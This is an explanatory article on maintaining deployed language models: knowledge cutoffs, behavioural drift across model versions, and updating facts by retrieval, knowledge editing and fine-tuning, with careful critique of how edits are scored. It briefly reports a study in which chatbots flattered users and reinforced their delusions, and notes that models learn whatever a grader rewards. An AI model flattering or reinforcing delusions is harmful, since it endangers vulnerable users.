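# Maintaining deployed language models: updating, unlearning and retesting

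## What changes after a model is deployed

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are chat interfaces to such models. The developer trains a model for months, tests it and releases it, then mostly leaves its internals unchanged. Meanwhile, governments pass laws, companies rename products, and users ask questions that nobody anticipated during training. Maintenance means keeping a released model correct and useful without breaking what it already does well. In ordinary software, a programmer can update an outdated tax rate by editing the line of code that holds it, but a language model stores the tax rate, the grammar of the sentence around it and the tendency to decline dangerous requests in one shared set of numbers.

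### Training, freezing and the knowledge cutoff

Those numbers are the model's weights. A large model has billions of them, and they start out random. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, sets them by having the model predict text. Training software feeds the model a passage from a huge collection of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the actual next token more probable. Formally, it lowers the loss −log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), where θ stands for the weights and x_t for the t-th token, over trillions of tokens. Predicting well requires facts as well as grammar. For example, a model cannot put high probability on "Canberra" after "the capital of Australia is" unless something in its weights encodes the answer.

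A pretrained model only continues text, and may follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, partly through fine-tuning, which uses the same arithmetic as pretraining on a much smaller set of conversations that show the replies the developer wants. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and the software makes high-scoring replies more probable. The grader may be a person, a second model, or an automatic check that runs the code the model wrote. Nobody has to write out the ideal reply, but the model learns whatever the grader rewards, which may differ from what the developer meant. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5, released that September, was pretrained on large and diverse datasets for language ability, then underwent substantial post-training to bring its behaviour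 into line with the company's published statement of values.

After training, the developer freezes the weights, and ordinary conversations do not change them. If a chatbot seems to remember last week's conversation, it is because the product stored some notes from it and added them to the new conversation.

*Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's life into six phases: setting requirements, building the dataset, development, testing, deployment, and "maintenance and evolution". Most commercial models follow a simpler sequence: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, replace. Replacement can be abrupt. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the GPT-5.1 models were removed from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, and existing conversations with them continued on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4.

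Freezing gives every model a knowledge cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the cutoff of Claude Fable 5 at January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the model's specification page, lists a release date of 9 June 2026 and a retirement date no earlier than 9 June 2027. The model's newest training data was therefore about five months old at release and will be about seventeen months old by the earliest retirement date. The gap at release was longer for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat* gives a cutoff of 30 September 2024 for the version in ChatGPT.

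### The model and the system around it

Users always reach a deployed model's weights through layers of instructions and software. The provider starts every conversation with standing instructions, called a system prompt. The product may also look up documents and give them to the model (retrieval), block some inputs or outputs with filters, send difficult questions to a different model, or set how long the model reasons before it answers. Developers who call the model from their own programs, through an interface called an API, get fewer of these layers and can add their own.

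The layers can change which of two model versions scores higher on a test. Anthropic tests political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite sides. Through the API, with no added instructions, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of cases, slightly less often than its predecessor, Sonnet 5 (45.7%). On claude.ai, where the system prompt includes an instruction to engage even-handedly, Sonnet 5.5 did so in 60.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 52.9%.

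### Four kinds of change

The probability of a reply y can be written as p_θ(y | s, h, x), where θ is the model's weights, s is everything the surrounding system contributes, h is the conversation so far, and x is the user's new message. When people complain that a model "has got worse", θ, s, h or x may have changed, or none of them may have.

| Kind of change | What moves | The same question, in a fresh conversation, on two dates |
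| --- | --- | --- |
| Staleness | The world | Same reply, now wrong |
| Shift in inputs | The mix of messages x that users send | Same reply, still right, but users ask other things |
| Behavioural drift | The weights θ or the system s | Different reply |
| Change within a conversation | The history h | Same reply; the difference appears only in later turns |

A shift in inputs is the easiest change to overlook because the product itself stays the same. A support chatbot that handled billing questions well may do badly once its owner starts selling in a second country and customers ask about customs duty. Its average quality falls even though it would answer any given question as it did before.

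A model draws its words at random from the probabilities it computes, so two runs of an unchanged model rarely match exactly. Drift is a change in those probabilities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) accordingly defines a model's disposition as its stable tendencies to behave in particular ways, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction, and disposition drift as any change in those tendencies.

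A model's behaviour can change within a conversation without any update, because each turn lengthens the conversation history and the model conditions on all of it. Tests that score only the first reply cannot detect this change. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, scores first replies, but the paper also reports collecting 229 real conversations in which the opening turn was clean and the first violation came within two to five turns. According to the paper, many harmful behaviours first appear only at that stage.

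Three cases put pressure on these definitions.

In the first case, a fact changes but the weights do not. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. If asked whether paying subscribers can still choose GPT-4o, a model whose training data ended in August 2025 would probably say yes from its weights alone. That answer was right in January but wrong by March. The model has become stale without any drift in its behaviour, and retrieval can fix this by adding the retirement notice to the model's context. If the developer corrects the weights instead, the model's behaviour does change, and the developer wants that change to affect only this fact.

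In the second case, the developer changes the model's weights but keeps its name. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes the API name chat-latest as a pointer to whatever fast model ChatGPT currently uses, and warns that the company will regularly update that model. The resulting change in behaviour counts as drift even when the developer intended and announced it. The retrained model may be just as stale as before, since a developer can alter a model's manner without teaching it anything about the past year.

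The third case, where only the provider's instructions change, is the one that really needs the distinction between model and system. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational through what it called a system prompt update. The product drifted and the model did not. Anthropic had a less happy experience that spring with Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a wave of complaints to three changes, none of them to the weights:

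- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- From 26 March a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle for an hour, so that Claude carried on working with less and less record of why it had started. Engineers fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April a new line in the system prompt capped final replies at 100 words unless the task needed more. It had passed several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one of them, and the line came out on 20 April.

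A developer calling the same models through the API would have seen none of this. The model weights were identical in February and April, but Claude Code had changed for its users.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Behavioural drift became a public controversy in the summer of 2023, over models that are now several generations old. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with almost no randomness in sampling, and found some very large differences between the versions.

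| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this number prime? (correct) | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers" in an interval (correct) | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (answered directly) | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Code that runs and passes tests as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
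| The same code with surrounding text removed | 52.0% | 70.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |

After headlines about GPT-4 getting stupider, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model's capabilities are different from its behaviour. Pretraining, which is very expensive, gives a model its capabilities. Fine-tuning, which is cheap and frequent, determines which of them appear in response to a given prompt. A change in a model's answers is therefore weak evidence that it has lost an ability.

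They were right about code, as the last two rows of the table show. The June version of GPT-4 had begun to wrap its programs in formatting marks, which made them fail when the reply was run unedited. With the marks removed, the June programs were better than the March ones. The revised paper includes this check, which was missing from the first version.

The evidence on prime numbers is less clear. Chen and colleagues first tested only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June one nearly always guessed "composite", with no real skill in either. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. But Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than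 four in five of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that spots even numbers and otherwise guesses "prime" would do well on Chen and colleagues' composites and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's. The June GPT-4 clearly did stop following the instruction to think step by step. Its average reply to these questions shrank from 638 characters to 4, and the step-by-step prompt, which had raised accuracy by 24 points in March, made no difference in June. Neither side tested whether another prompt would have recovered the March performance.

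The study is good evidence that the models' behavior drifted, but poor evidence that they got worse. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou himself declined to call either model better or worse in general. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that drift without decline still breaks products that feed a model's replies straight into other software. Average scores can also hide many of the changes. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's score fell by only about four points, yet 12.2% of its answers changed, so the update had fixed some errors and introduced others.

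Sudden shifts in ChatGPT's scores suggest deliberate updates, since frozen weights do not change on their own. In *ChatLog* (2023), Tu and colleagues tracked the scores month by month and found that they shifted from March to April and again from June to July, with little movement in between. On a reading-comprehension test, the score fell from 58.07% to 48.20% between March and April.

### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

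Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled with different dates. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, encountered the harder case, in which the label stays the same. They studied how chatbots treat users who are sliding into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. A second model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns, starting from each of 14 opening messages. Graders marked every reply for four harmful behaviours (flattery, escalation, reinforcing a delusion, harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushing back, calming things down, changing the subject, referring the user to help), rating the strength of each from one to three.

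Researchers tested ChatGPT-5 in early October 2025 through the API name gpt-5-chat-latest. Sam Paech, a co-author of their paper, had run the same 14 openings through the same name in mid-August for his own benchmark. Harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones roughly ten to one in August, but the balance had reversed by October. GPT-4o, tested the same way, scored about the same both times. This makes the result persuasive, because a change in the simulated user or the grading should have moved GPT-4o's scores as well.

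The evidence for the direction of the reversal is stronger than the evidence for its size. There were only 14 conversations on each date, and the comparison relies on a single AI grader. Kirgis and colleagues describe the October gap as of the same order as August's, but their human graders, who scored only the October conversations, gave helpful behaviour 5.05 and harmful behaviour 1.95, a ratio well short of ten to one.

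The cause was very probably OpenAI's 3 October update to ChatGPT's default model, which was meant to improve its responses to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 0.273 for the 15 August version to 0.926 for the updated one. OpenAI built the test around cases that its models were getting wrong, so the low starting figure does not describe typical use. Kirgis and colleagues do not make this connection, which is an inference from the dates and the kind of behaviour. OpenAI announced the update in its release notes that day, but if the inference is correct, a developer who watched only the API name would have had no sign of the change.

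Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" when the system tested can differ from the one deployed a day later. This is fair when a model name can point to different versions over time, but it is too strong for a snapshot, a dated version whose weights stay fixed, because the results remain true of that version.

Their other findings show what else a single score can miss. GPT-4o scored 12.70 for harmful behaviour through the API and 7.40 in the ordinary chat window, although OpenAI presents the two as near equivalents. In the chat window, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often overall. But GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased towards the end, when a user who has kept spiralling presumably needs them most.

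### Learning the new and keeping the old

The October update had a large effect in the area OpenAI was targeting. Over the same interval, accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, fell from 0.46 to 0.44, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 0.49 to 0.52. These changes are small and may be partly due to chance, but the way training works gives maintainers reason to worry about such side effects.

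A small training step on new data changes the weights by −η∇L_new, where η is the step size, L_new is the loss on the new data, and ∇L_new is its gradient, the direction in weight space in which that loss rises fastest. The loss on an older skill, L_old, then changes by approximately −η ∇L_new · ∇L_old, so the old skill improves if the two gradients point in similar directions and gets worse if they point in opposing ones. Measuring L_new doesn't reveal which is happening, because the new data doesn't cover the old skill. When an old skill gets much worse, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. A model's tendency to refuse certain requests is as vulnerable as its factual knowledge, because both are stored in the same weights.

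Neural network researchers have called the conflict between learning new material and retaining old material the stability-plasticity dilemma since the 1980s. A network that can absorb new material will overwrite some of what it learned earlier, and preventing all overwriting would also prevent learning. Leaving a deployed model frozen is the fully stable choice, but its knowledge becomes more out of date every day. Retraining it freely on this year's text is the plastic choice, which updates the model but overwrites some of its earlier learning.

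A maintenance cycle begins with single facts, which a developer can supply through retrieval, write into a small part of the weights by knowledge editing, or teach by fine-tuning. When too much has changed for that, the developer refreshes the whole model with newer data and uses consolidation methods to limit what the refresh overwrites. Unlearning removes obsolete or dangerous knowledge. The developer then measures how behaviour has drifted, partly with a regression suite (a fixed set of tests run on every version), and searches for new failures by red-teaming, or deliberately attacking the model. Someone has to decide how long those results remain valid and when to test again. The final step is release, which the developer can reverse. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, after automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content.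 The update was meant to improve the length of replies.

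## Updating single facts: retrieval, knowledge editing and fine-tuning

Suppose a company called Northwind replaces its chief executive, Ana Ruiz, with Tom Okafor on 1 March. A model with an earlier knowledge cutoff will still name Ruiz as chief executive. Its maintainer can correct this by retrieval, knowledge editing or fine-tuning. Retraining on a large new corpus would also work, but it costs far too much to update one fact.

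Researchers usually judge such an update by four properties. Reliability means that the model gives the new answer to the question used in the update. Generalization means that it also does so when the question is reworded ("Who runs Northwind?"). Locality means that unrelated answers don't change. Portability means that the model can reason with the new fact, for example to work out where Northwind's chief executive went to university. None of the four covers facts about the past, such as that Ruiz ran Northwind in February, which a good update should also preserve.

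### Retrieval: looking the fact up

A retrieval system keeps a store of documents or short records outside the model. An embedding model, which is a small neural network, turns each record into a list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a user asks who runs Northwind, the system embeds the question, finds the records with the closest vectors and pastes them into the prompt. The main model can then take the answer from the prompt. To update a fact, the maintainer adds one record to the store, and can delete it just as easily.

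Dates cause trouble, because embeddings capture a text's topic much better than its time. "Who ran Northwind in January?" and "Who ran Northwind in June?" have nearly the same vector, so the store returns much the same records for both. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, therefore put the date into the ranking. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the field's name for this method.) A model first works out which period the question is about. A record from inside that period has a time distance Δ of zero. For any other record, Δ is the number of days between it and the nearer end of the period. The system then ranks records by

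score = α · similarity + (1 − α) · e^(−Δ/τ)

with α = 0.75 and τ = 180 days. A record that lies 180 days outside the period loses about 0.16 points, which it can make up if its similarity to the question is 0.21 higher.

The formula treats records from before and after the period alike, although most facts stay true until something changes them. One question in the benchmark asks who was the world's richest person on 20 August 2025. The answer is Elon Musk, who had regained the title in June 2024 and still held it. Larry Ellison took it for a day on 10 September 2025. Ellison's record is 21 days from the date in question and Musk's is 438, so Ellison's gets the higher time score. To compensate, the system retrieves four records for each subject and sorts them by date, so the model can work out who held the title in August.

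### Knowledge editing: ROME and MEMIT

Knowledge editing depends on a theory of where models store facts. A language model is a stack of layers. Each has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately using two matrices. Many researchers treat the second matrix, W, as a lookup table that takes in a key and returns a value. For example, the key might be a vector k that represents "Northwind", and the value is then the vector v = Wk, which carries what the model associates with Northwind.

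ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, rewrites one of these associations. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, describe it and its successor MEMIT as an unusual kind of fine-tuning, in which gradient descent finds a target and a formula then changes the weights. For Northwind it goes like this:

1. **Choose the layer.** Researchers run the model on prompts about known facts, then add noise to the subject's name so that the model loses the answer. They restore the original internal vectors one at a time and note which of them bring the answer back. This procedure, causal tracing, points to the feed-forward parts of middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. It settles the layer for all later edits.
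2. **Find the key.** The software feeds in "The chief executive of Northwind is" and records the vector k\* that enters W at the last token of "Northwind".
3. **Find the value.** Gradient descent searches for an output vector v\* that would make the model continue with "Tom Okafor". It minimises the average of −log p(Tom Okafor | prefix + prompt) over several random prefixes, so that the edit will hold in different contexts. No weights change at this step.
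4. **Rewrite the matrix.** The software replaces W with a matrix W′ that turns k\* into v\* and changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) k\*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Here C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces and is typically computed from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia. The term v\* − Wk\* is the correction needed in the output, and the factor with C⁻¹ concentrates the update on directions that ordinary text rarely uses.

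MEMIT edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers (layers 4 to 8 in Llama 3 8B, a small model whose weights Meta publishes). It no longer insists that every new key produce exactly its target value. Instead it minimises

λ Σ ‖W′k₀ − Wk₀‖² + Σ ‖W′k − v‖²

where the first sum runs over keys to preserve and the second over the new facts. A larger λ protects old knowledge at the expense of the edits.

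This design makes it hard to change a fact for some dates and not others. Language models process text from left to right, so in "The chief executive of Northwind in February was", the vector at "Northwind" is the same whichever month follows. Each key has only one value, so an edit that makes the model output "Okafor" as the chief executive will tend to do so for February too.

### Knowledge editing: GRACE and WISE

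GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged and keep their edits in a side memory. GRACE stores the internal vector that the Northwind question produces at a chosen layer, together with a replacement vector that leads to "Tom Okafor". If a later question produces a vector within a set distance of the stored one, GRACE swaps in the replacement. Otherwise the model runs as before. Increasing the distance makes the edit apply to more rephrasings of the question, but questions about other companies can then trigger it too.

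WISE copies one feed-forward matrix and trains only the copy. For each prompt, a router selects either the original or the copy. To stop edits from overwriting each other, WISE trains each group of edits on its own random subset of the copy's weights and merges the results.

### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Fine-tuning doesn't require the maintainer to know where the model stores a fact. The maintainer writes training examples such as "Who is the chief executive of Northwind? Tom Okafor", and the usual training procedure makes the answer more probable. LoRA reduces the number of values to train by freezing each chosen weight matrix W and learning a correction BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. The model then computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction (B has eight columns and A has eight rows) has 65,536 trainable values, compared with 16.8 million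 in W.

MEMIT's formula has an explicit term for the knowledge it should preserve, while ordinary LoRA training has no such term and relies on the correction being small. Developers can add protections to LoRA training, but these are part of consolidation.

### The three methods on the same events

Liu and colleagues tested all three approaches on real changes. They chose ten fast-moving areas, including corporate leadership, sports transfers and economic policy, and used a language model to extract 513 dated facts from Wikipedia covering 1 January 2024 to 31 October 2025. They then assembled five kinds of question:

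- 111 historical questions about events before 2024, such as who was the world's richest person in March 2014.
- 513 simple current questions, each of which a single dated record answers.
- 218 questions that need several records about one subject, such as who held the title at any point in 2024.
- 59 questions that combine different subjects, such as which company's share surge cost Musk the title on 10 September 2025.
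- 817 commonsense questions from an existing test, TruthfulQA, to check that unrelated abilities survive.

They chose models for their old cutoffs, since a model that already knew the events would spoil the test. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B all stop in 2023. These models are far behind today's, so the differences between methods matter more than the absolute scores. Liu and colleagues ran the editing methods and LoRA on Llama only. Its results, in per cent correct, were:

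| Method | Historical | Simple current | Several records | Several subjects | Commonsense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No update | 46 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 46 |
| ROME | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 45 |
| MEMIT | 25 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 43 |
| WISE | 47 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 47 |
| LoRA | 35 | 71 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Plain retrieval | 11 | 80 | 40 | 17 | 45 |
| Retrieval with repeated searches | 6 | 65 | 47 | 32 | 48 |
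| Chronos (time-ordered retrieval) | 50 | 92 | 64 | 61 | 51 |

After editing with ROME, the model answered questions about current events less accurately than it did with no update at all. Its commonsense score hardly changed, so the model still worked, but it lost knowledge of the past. One would expect this loss from a method that stores one value per subject if the historical questions mostly concern the same subjects as the edits, as the richest-person example does.

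WISE's scores are almost the same as those for no update, and it did no damage because it taught the model almost nothing. Liu and colleagues instead conclude that later edits overwrote earlier ones, because WISE answered "Elon Musk" for every date they show, even though the richest-person title changed hands four times between January and June 2024. But Musk also held the title when 2024 began, so the unedited model may well have given the same answer.

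The LoRA-tuned model scored 71% on individual facts but could rarely combine them. It answered 4% of the questions that need several records, compared with 40% for plain retrieval. LoRA also reduced the number of historical questions the model answered correctly from 51 to 39, and lowered its commonsense score by about five points.

### Why retrieval damaged answers about the past

Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so forgetting cannot explain the fall from 46% to 11% on historical questions. The cause is probably the prompt. For plain retrieval, Liu and colleagues instructed the model to answer using only the retrieved facts, and every fact in the store dated from 2024 or 2025. A model that followed this instruction could not use what it had learned about 2014. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, also fell, from 61% to 10%.

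In their own system, Chronos, the model first extracts the subjects and the period from the question. Chronos then fetches records using the dated ranking described above and puts them on a timeline. It prompts the model to list, with dates, any relevant events from its training, and adds those too. The model may then run one more search or supply a missing link. For the question about Musk's lost title, the store held records of Ellison's rise to first place and a jump in Oracle's share price, and the model added that Ellison had co-founded Oracle. Finally, Chronos gives the model the overall timeline and a separate one for each subject, and prompts it for an answer.

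Liu and colleagues credit the ordering of events for the improvement, and they have good evidence for this on current questions. When they removed the separate timelines, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 67% to 50% on questions that need several records and from 71% to 51% on those that combine subjects. The improvement in historical answers came instead from the step in which the model writes down what it knows. Without that step, historical accuracy fell from 64% to 6%, while removing any other component lowered it by less than four points.

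An obvious missing control is plain retrieval with one extra prompt line that lets the model use its own knowledge when the records don't reach back far enough. That might recover most of the loss on historical questions without running the model several times per question. It would also help to store past facts explicitly. A maintainer who adds Okafor's appointment should also record the dates of Ruiz's tenure, so that retrieval returns both for a question about February.

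### How researchers score an edit

A deployed model needs far more than one correction, and until 2025 the published results for editing looked excellent, with success rates close to 100%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that much of this success came from the way researchers marked the answers. They compared the usual test with one closer to ordinary use:

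| | Usual test | Realistic test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | The bare question | The question with task instructions |
| Generation | The test supplies the correct token after each step (teacher forcing) | The model continues from its own tokens |
| Length | The test cuts the answer to the length of the correct one | The model runs until it reaches a normal stopping point |
| Marking | Share of tokens that match | A second model marks the whole answer right or wrong |

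Teacher forcing can give a model credit for an answer it would not have produced. Suppose the correct answer is "Tom Okafor", but the edited model begins with "Ana". The test replaces this with "Tom" and has the model predict the next word. If the model then produces "Okafor", the test marks the answer half correct, although a user would have read "Ana Ruiz".

Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model. Across six editing methods and three models of seven or eight billion weights, average reliability on QAEdit was 96% under the usual test and 39% under the realistic one. On ZsRE, an older dataset on which editing methods had done well, the average fell from 96% to 44%, so the difficulty of QAEdit's questions explains little of the drop. GRACE's reliability fell most. With Llama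 3 8B on ZsRE, it fell from 99.9% to 3.6%, while ROME's fell from 99.6% to 82%.

Much of the loss appeared when the model's output had no length limit. In a controlled comparison on Llama 3 8B, with the other three conditions already realistic, removing the limit cut ROME's score from 78% to 56% and WISE's from 48% to 11%. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, answered Röntgen and then kept repeating the name. Another correctly answered that April Fools' Day ends at noon on 1 April, but then added text that changed the date to 2 April.

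The Röntgen model had arguably learned the fact and only failed to stop, which a product could partly fix by trimming the output. Trimming wouldn't be a complete fix, since WISE scored 48% with the realistic prompt and marking even when the answer was cut to the right length. The marking is also open to question. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out that the correct answers in these datasets usually have fewer than five tokens, while the tests often let models write up to 512, and argues that this mismatch biases the judging model. It still agrees that teacher forcing inflates scores.

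### A thousand edits in a row

Yang and colleagues then applied 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another, which is closer to what maintenance requires. Under realistic testing, reliability averaged 9.3% across all methods. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5%, while the others averaged about 3%. ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less on all three models. The paper describes 9.3% as the average without FT-M, but the figure includes it.

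FT-M reached 40.5% but made models much worse at answering unrelated questions. On Llama 3 8B, it retained 23% of the edits, while accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 0.4%. GRACE preserved unrelated answers perfectly but gave the new answer about 2% of the time.

To see how the failure develops, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to apply 100 edits in five batches of 20, retesting the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch of edits worked well initially but became less reliable as more were applied, and each later batch was less successful than the one before. MEMIT did better with larger batches, and best when it processed all 1,000 facts together, but no method they tried in this way reached 30%.

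### Half a million edits

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, tested the methods on a much longer series. They built their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, by comparing successive copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, and turning the differences into questions. Its first version covers February to July 2024 in eight steps and has 506,035 question–answer pairs. Before any update, five models of seven or eight billion weights answered about 82% of these incorrectly. The benchmark also includes rephrased versions of the questions, versions in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective, unrelated questions, and questions that join two updated facts.

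ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred updates. WISE lasted longer, but its accuracy gradually fell and was roughly back where it started by 10,000 updates. Plain LoRA training did well for about 100,000 updates before it too declined, in some cases to below the original model's accuracy. Model merging, which blends the LoRA weights with earlier ones after each step, slowed learning at first but remained effective over the whole series.

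Retrieval beat all of them. It was almost perfect on the original questions, but the store held those exact questions with their answers. Its scores on rephrased questions (79%) and on questions in a character's voice (66%) are better evidence that it works. Even with the full store, answering took at most twice as long as with the model alone.

It had two weaknesses. As the store grew, the system more often retrieved irrelevant records instead of the right ones, and accuracy on older updates declined even though those updates were still stored. Retrieval also barely helped with questions that join two facts, such as which company makes the product that podcasts are named after. Answering that question requires one record linking podcasts to the iPod and another linking the iPod to Apple, but the iPod isn't mentioned in the question. The system found both records for only about 10% of such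 questions, and even then the models often failed to combine them. For Northwind, this means that retrieval will readily supply Okafor's name but may not supply his university. Searching repeatedly is a natural remedy, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment it raised the score on questions that combine subjects from 17% with plain retrieval to 32%.

### Do newer editing methods solve the problem?

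Several groups have since published methods that still work after thousands of edits. Many of their impressive scores come from the kind of test that Yang and colleagues criticised.

Gupta and colleagues published their method, ENCORE, shortly before Yang and colleagues' paper appeared. Its main contribution is explaining why repeated editing wrecks a model. One cause is overfitting. An unedited Llama 3 8B gives facts it has learned an average probability of 0.49, whereas a batch version of ROME pushes edited facts to 0.99. The other cause is growth in the edited matrices. A model adds up the outputs of all its layers, so a layer with unusually large outputs can outweigh the rest. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, the size (norm) of the edited matrices had grown more than tenfold, and the five edited layers supplied 85% of the total size of all the layers' outputs.

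ENCORE stops searching for v\* as soon as the new answer is the most probable, and adds a penalty λₙ‖W′ − W‖² to MEMIT's objective to keep the matrix from growing. After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, Llama models performed about as well as before on six general language tasks, which is strong evidence that a model can be edited without losing its general abilities.

The evidence that the edits themselves worked is weaker. Gupta and colleagues count an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. With Llama 3 8B, ENCORE scored 89% on this measure and MEMIT scored 50%, which is chance level. The measure doesn't check what the model writes, so an edit that makes Okafor more probable than Ruiz passes even if a third name is more probable than either.

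MEMOIR, by Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), develops the side-memory idea. It adds an empty matrix next to an existing one and lets each edit change only some of the new matrix's columns, 4,096 of 14,336 in Llama 3 8B. It chooses the columns based on the pattern of activity that a question produces, so similar questions select similar sets. For each new question, MEMOIR compares this pattern with those of all past edits. If the best match overlaps enough, MEMOIR switches on that edit's columns. Otherwise, it leaves the side memory off. For example, "Who runs Northwind?" should match the Okafor edit, while a question about the weather should match nothing.

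After 15,000 edits on ZsRE, MEMOIR's reliability was 0.87, compared with 0.43 for WISE, and answers to unrelated questions barely changed. But Wang and colleagues used bare questions and took their measures from the WISE paper, one of the papers whose procedures Yang and colleagues used to define the usual test. A high score on that test can mean little. GRACE's reliability was at least 0.99 in MEMOIR's results for Llama 3, at every number of edits tested, but only 3.6% on the same dataset in Yang and colleagues' realistic test, after a single edit. MEMOIR may well do better than GRACE in the realistic test, since it generalizes to rephrased questions far better, but its published scores don't establish this.

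The same critics later argued for ordinary fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) noted that in earlier comparisons, models had been trained on each fact until they memorised it before moving on to the next. Switching to repeated passes over the whole set, as in normal training, and changing nothing else raised FT-M's reliability on 1,000 ZsRE facts from 75% to 99.7% with Llama 3 8B and from 41% to 100% with Mistral 7B. Training on several facts at once then reduced the damage to general abilities, as did confining the changes to a well-chosen part of one layer. They report that the resulting method handles 100,000 edits and models of up to 72 billion weights.

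Those scores, measured on 1,000 facts, move in steps of a tenth of a percentage point, so each answer was marked either right or wrong, and partial credit cannot have inflated the scores. The result also means that, to add Okafor without losing last month's corrections, the maintainer should either keep every past edit and train on the whole collection again, or collect new facts for a while and add them in a batch. Yang, Tang and colleagues consider this practical because even a large collection of edits is tiny compared with the original training data.

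*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest series of edits. It examines why a few recent editors keep working over very long runs, and finds that all of them rescale each edit's gradient using a running average and spread from the edits so far. With this rescaling, early edits helped later ones succeed by making the running estimates more accurate. The paper's own version, StableEdit, begins with practice edits to get good estimates from the start. After 500,000 WikiBigEdit updates, Llama 3 8B scored 72% on the original questions, 67% on rephrased ones and 60% on those in a character's voice. Each edit took about a tenth of a second.

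The last two figures come close to the 79% and 66% that Thede and colleagues obtained with retrieval, which would have seemed out of reach in early 2025. However, Ma and colleagues may have marked answers more generously. They give an unedited Mistral 7B 39% on WikiBigEdit questions, whereas Thede and colleagues found that similar models answered only about 18% correctly. Credit for partly correct answers could explain the gap, but the two groups also used different versions of Mistral and possibly different samples.

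Stricter testing is spreading. *EtCon* (2025) adopts Yang and colleagues' design, asks the edited model to reason step by step, and has a stronger model mark the complete reply. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the model's freely generated answers as a core measure. Neither ENCORE's result at 10,000 edits nor MEMOIR's at 15,000 is supported by tests of this kind. A maintainer who used either method to write Okafor into the weights would still need to ask the edited model about Northwind in ordinary language and read its full answer.

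## Refreshing a whole model with newer data

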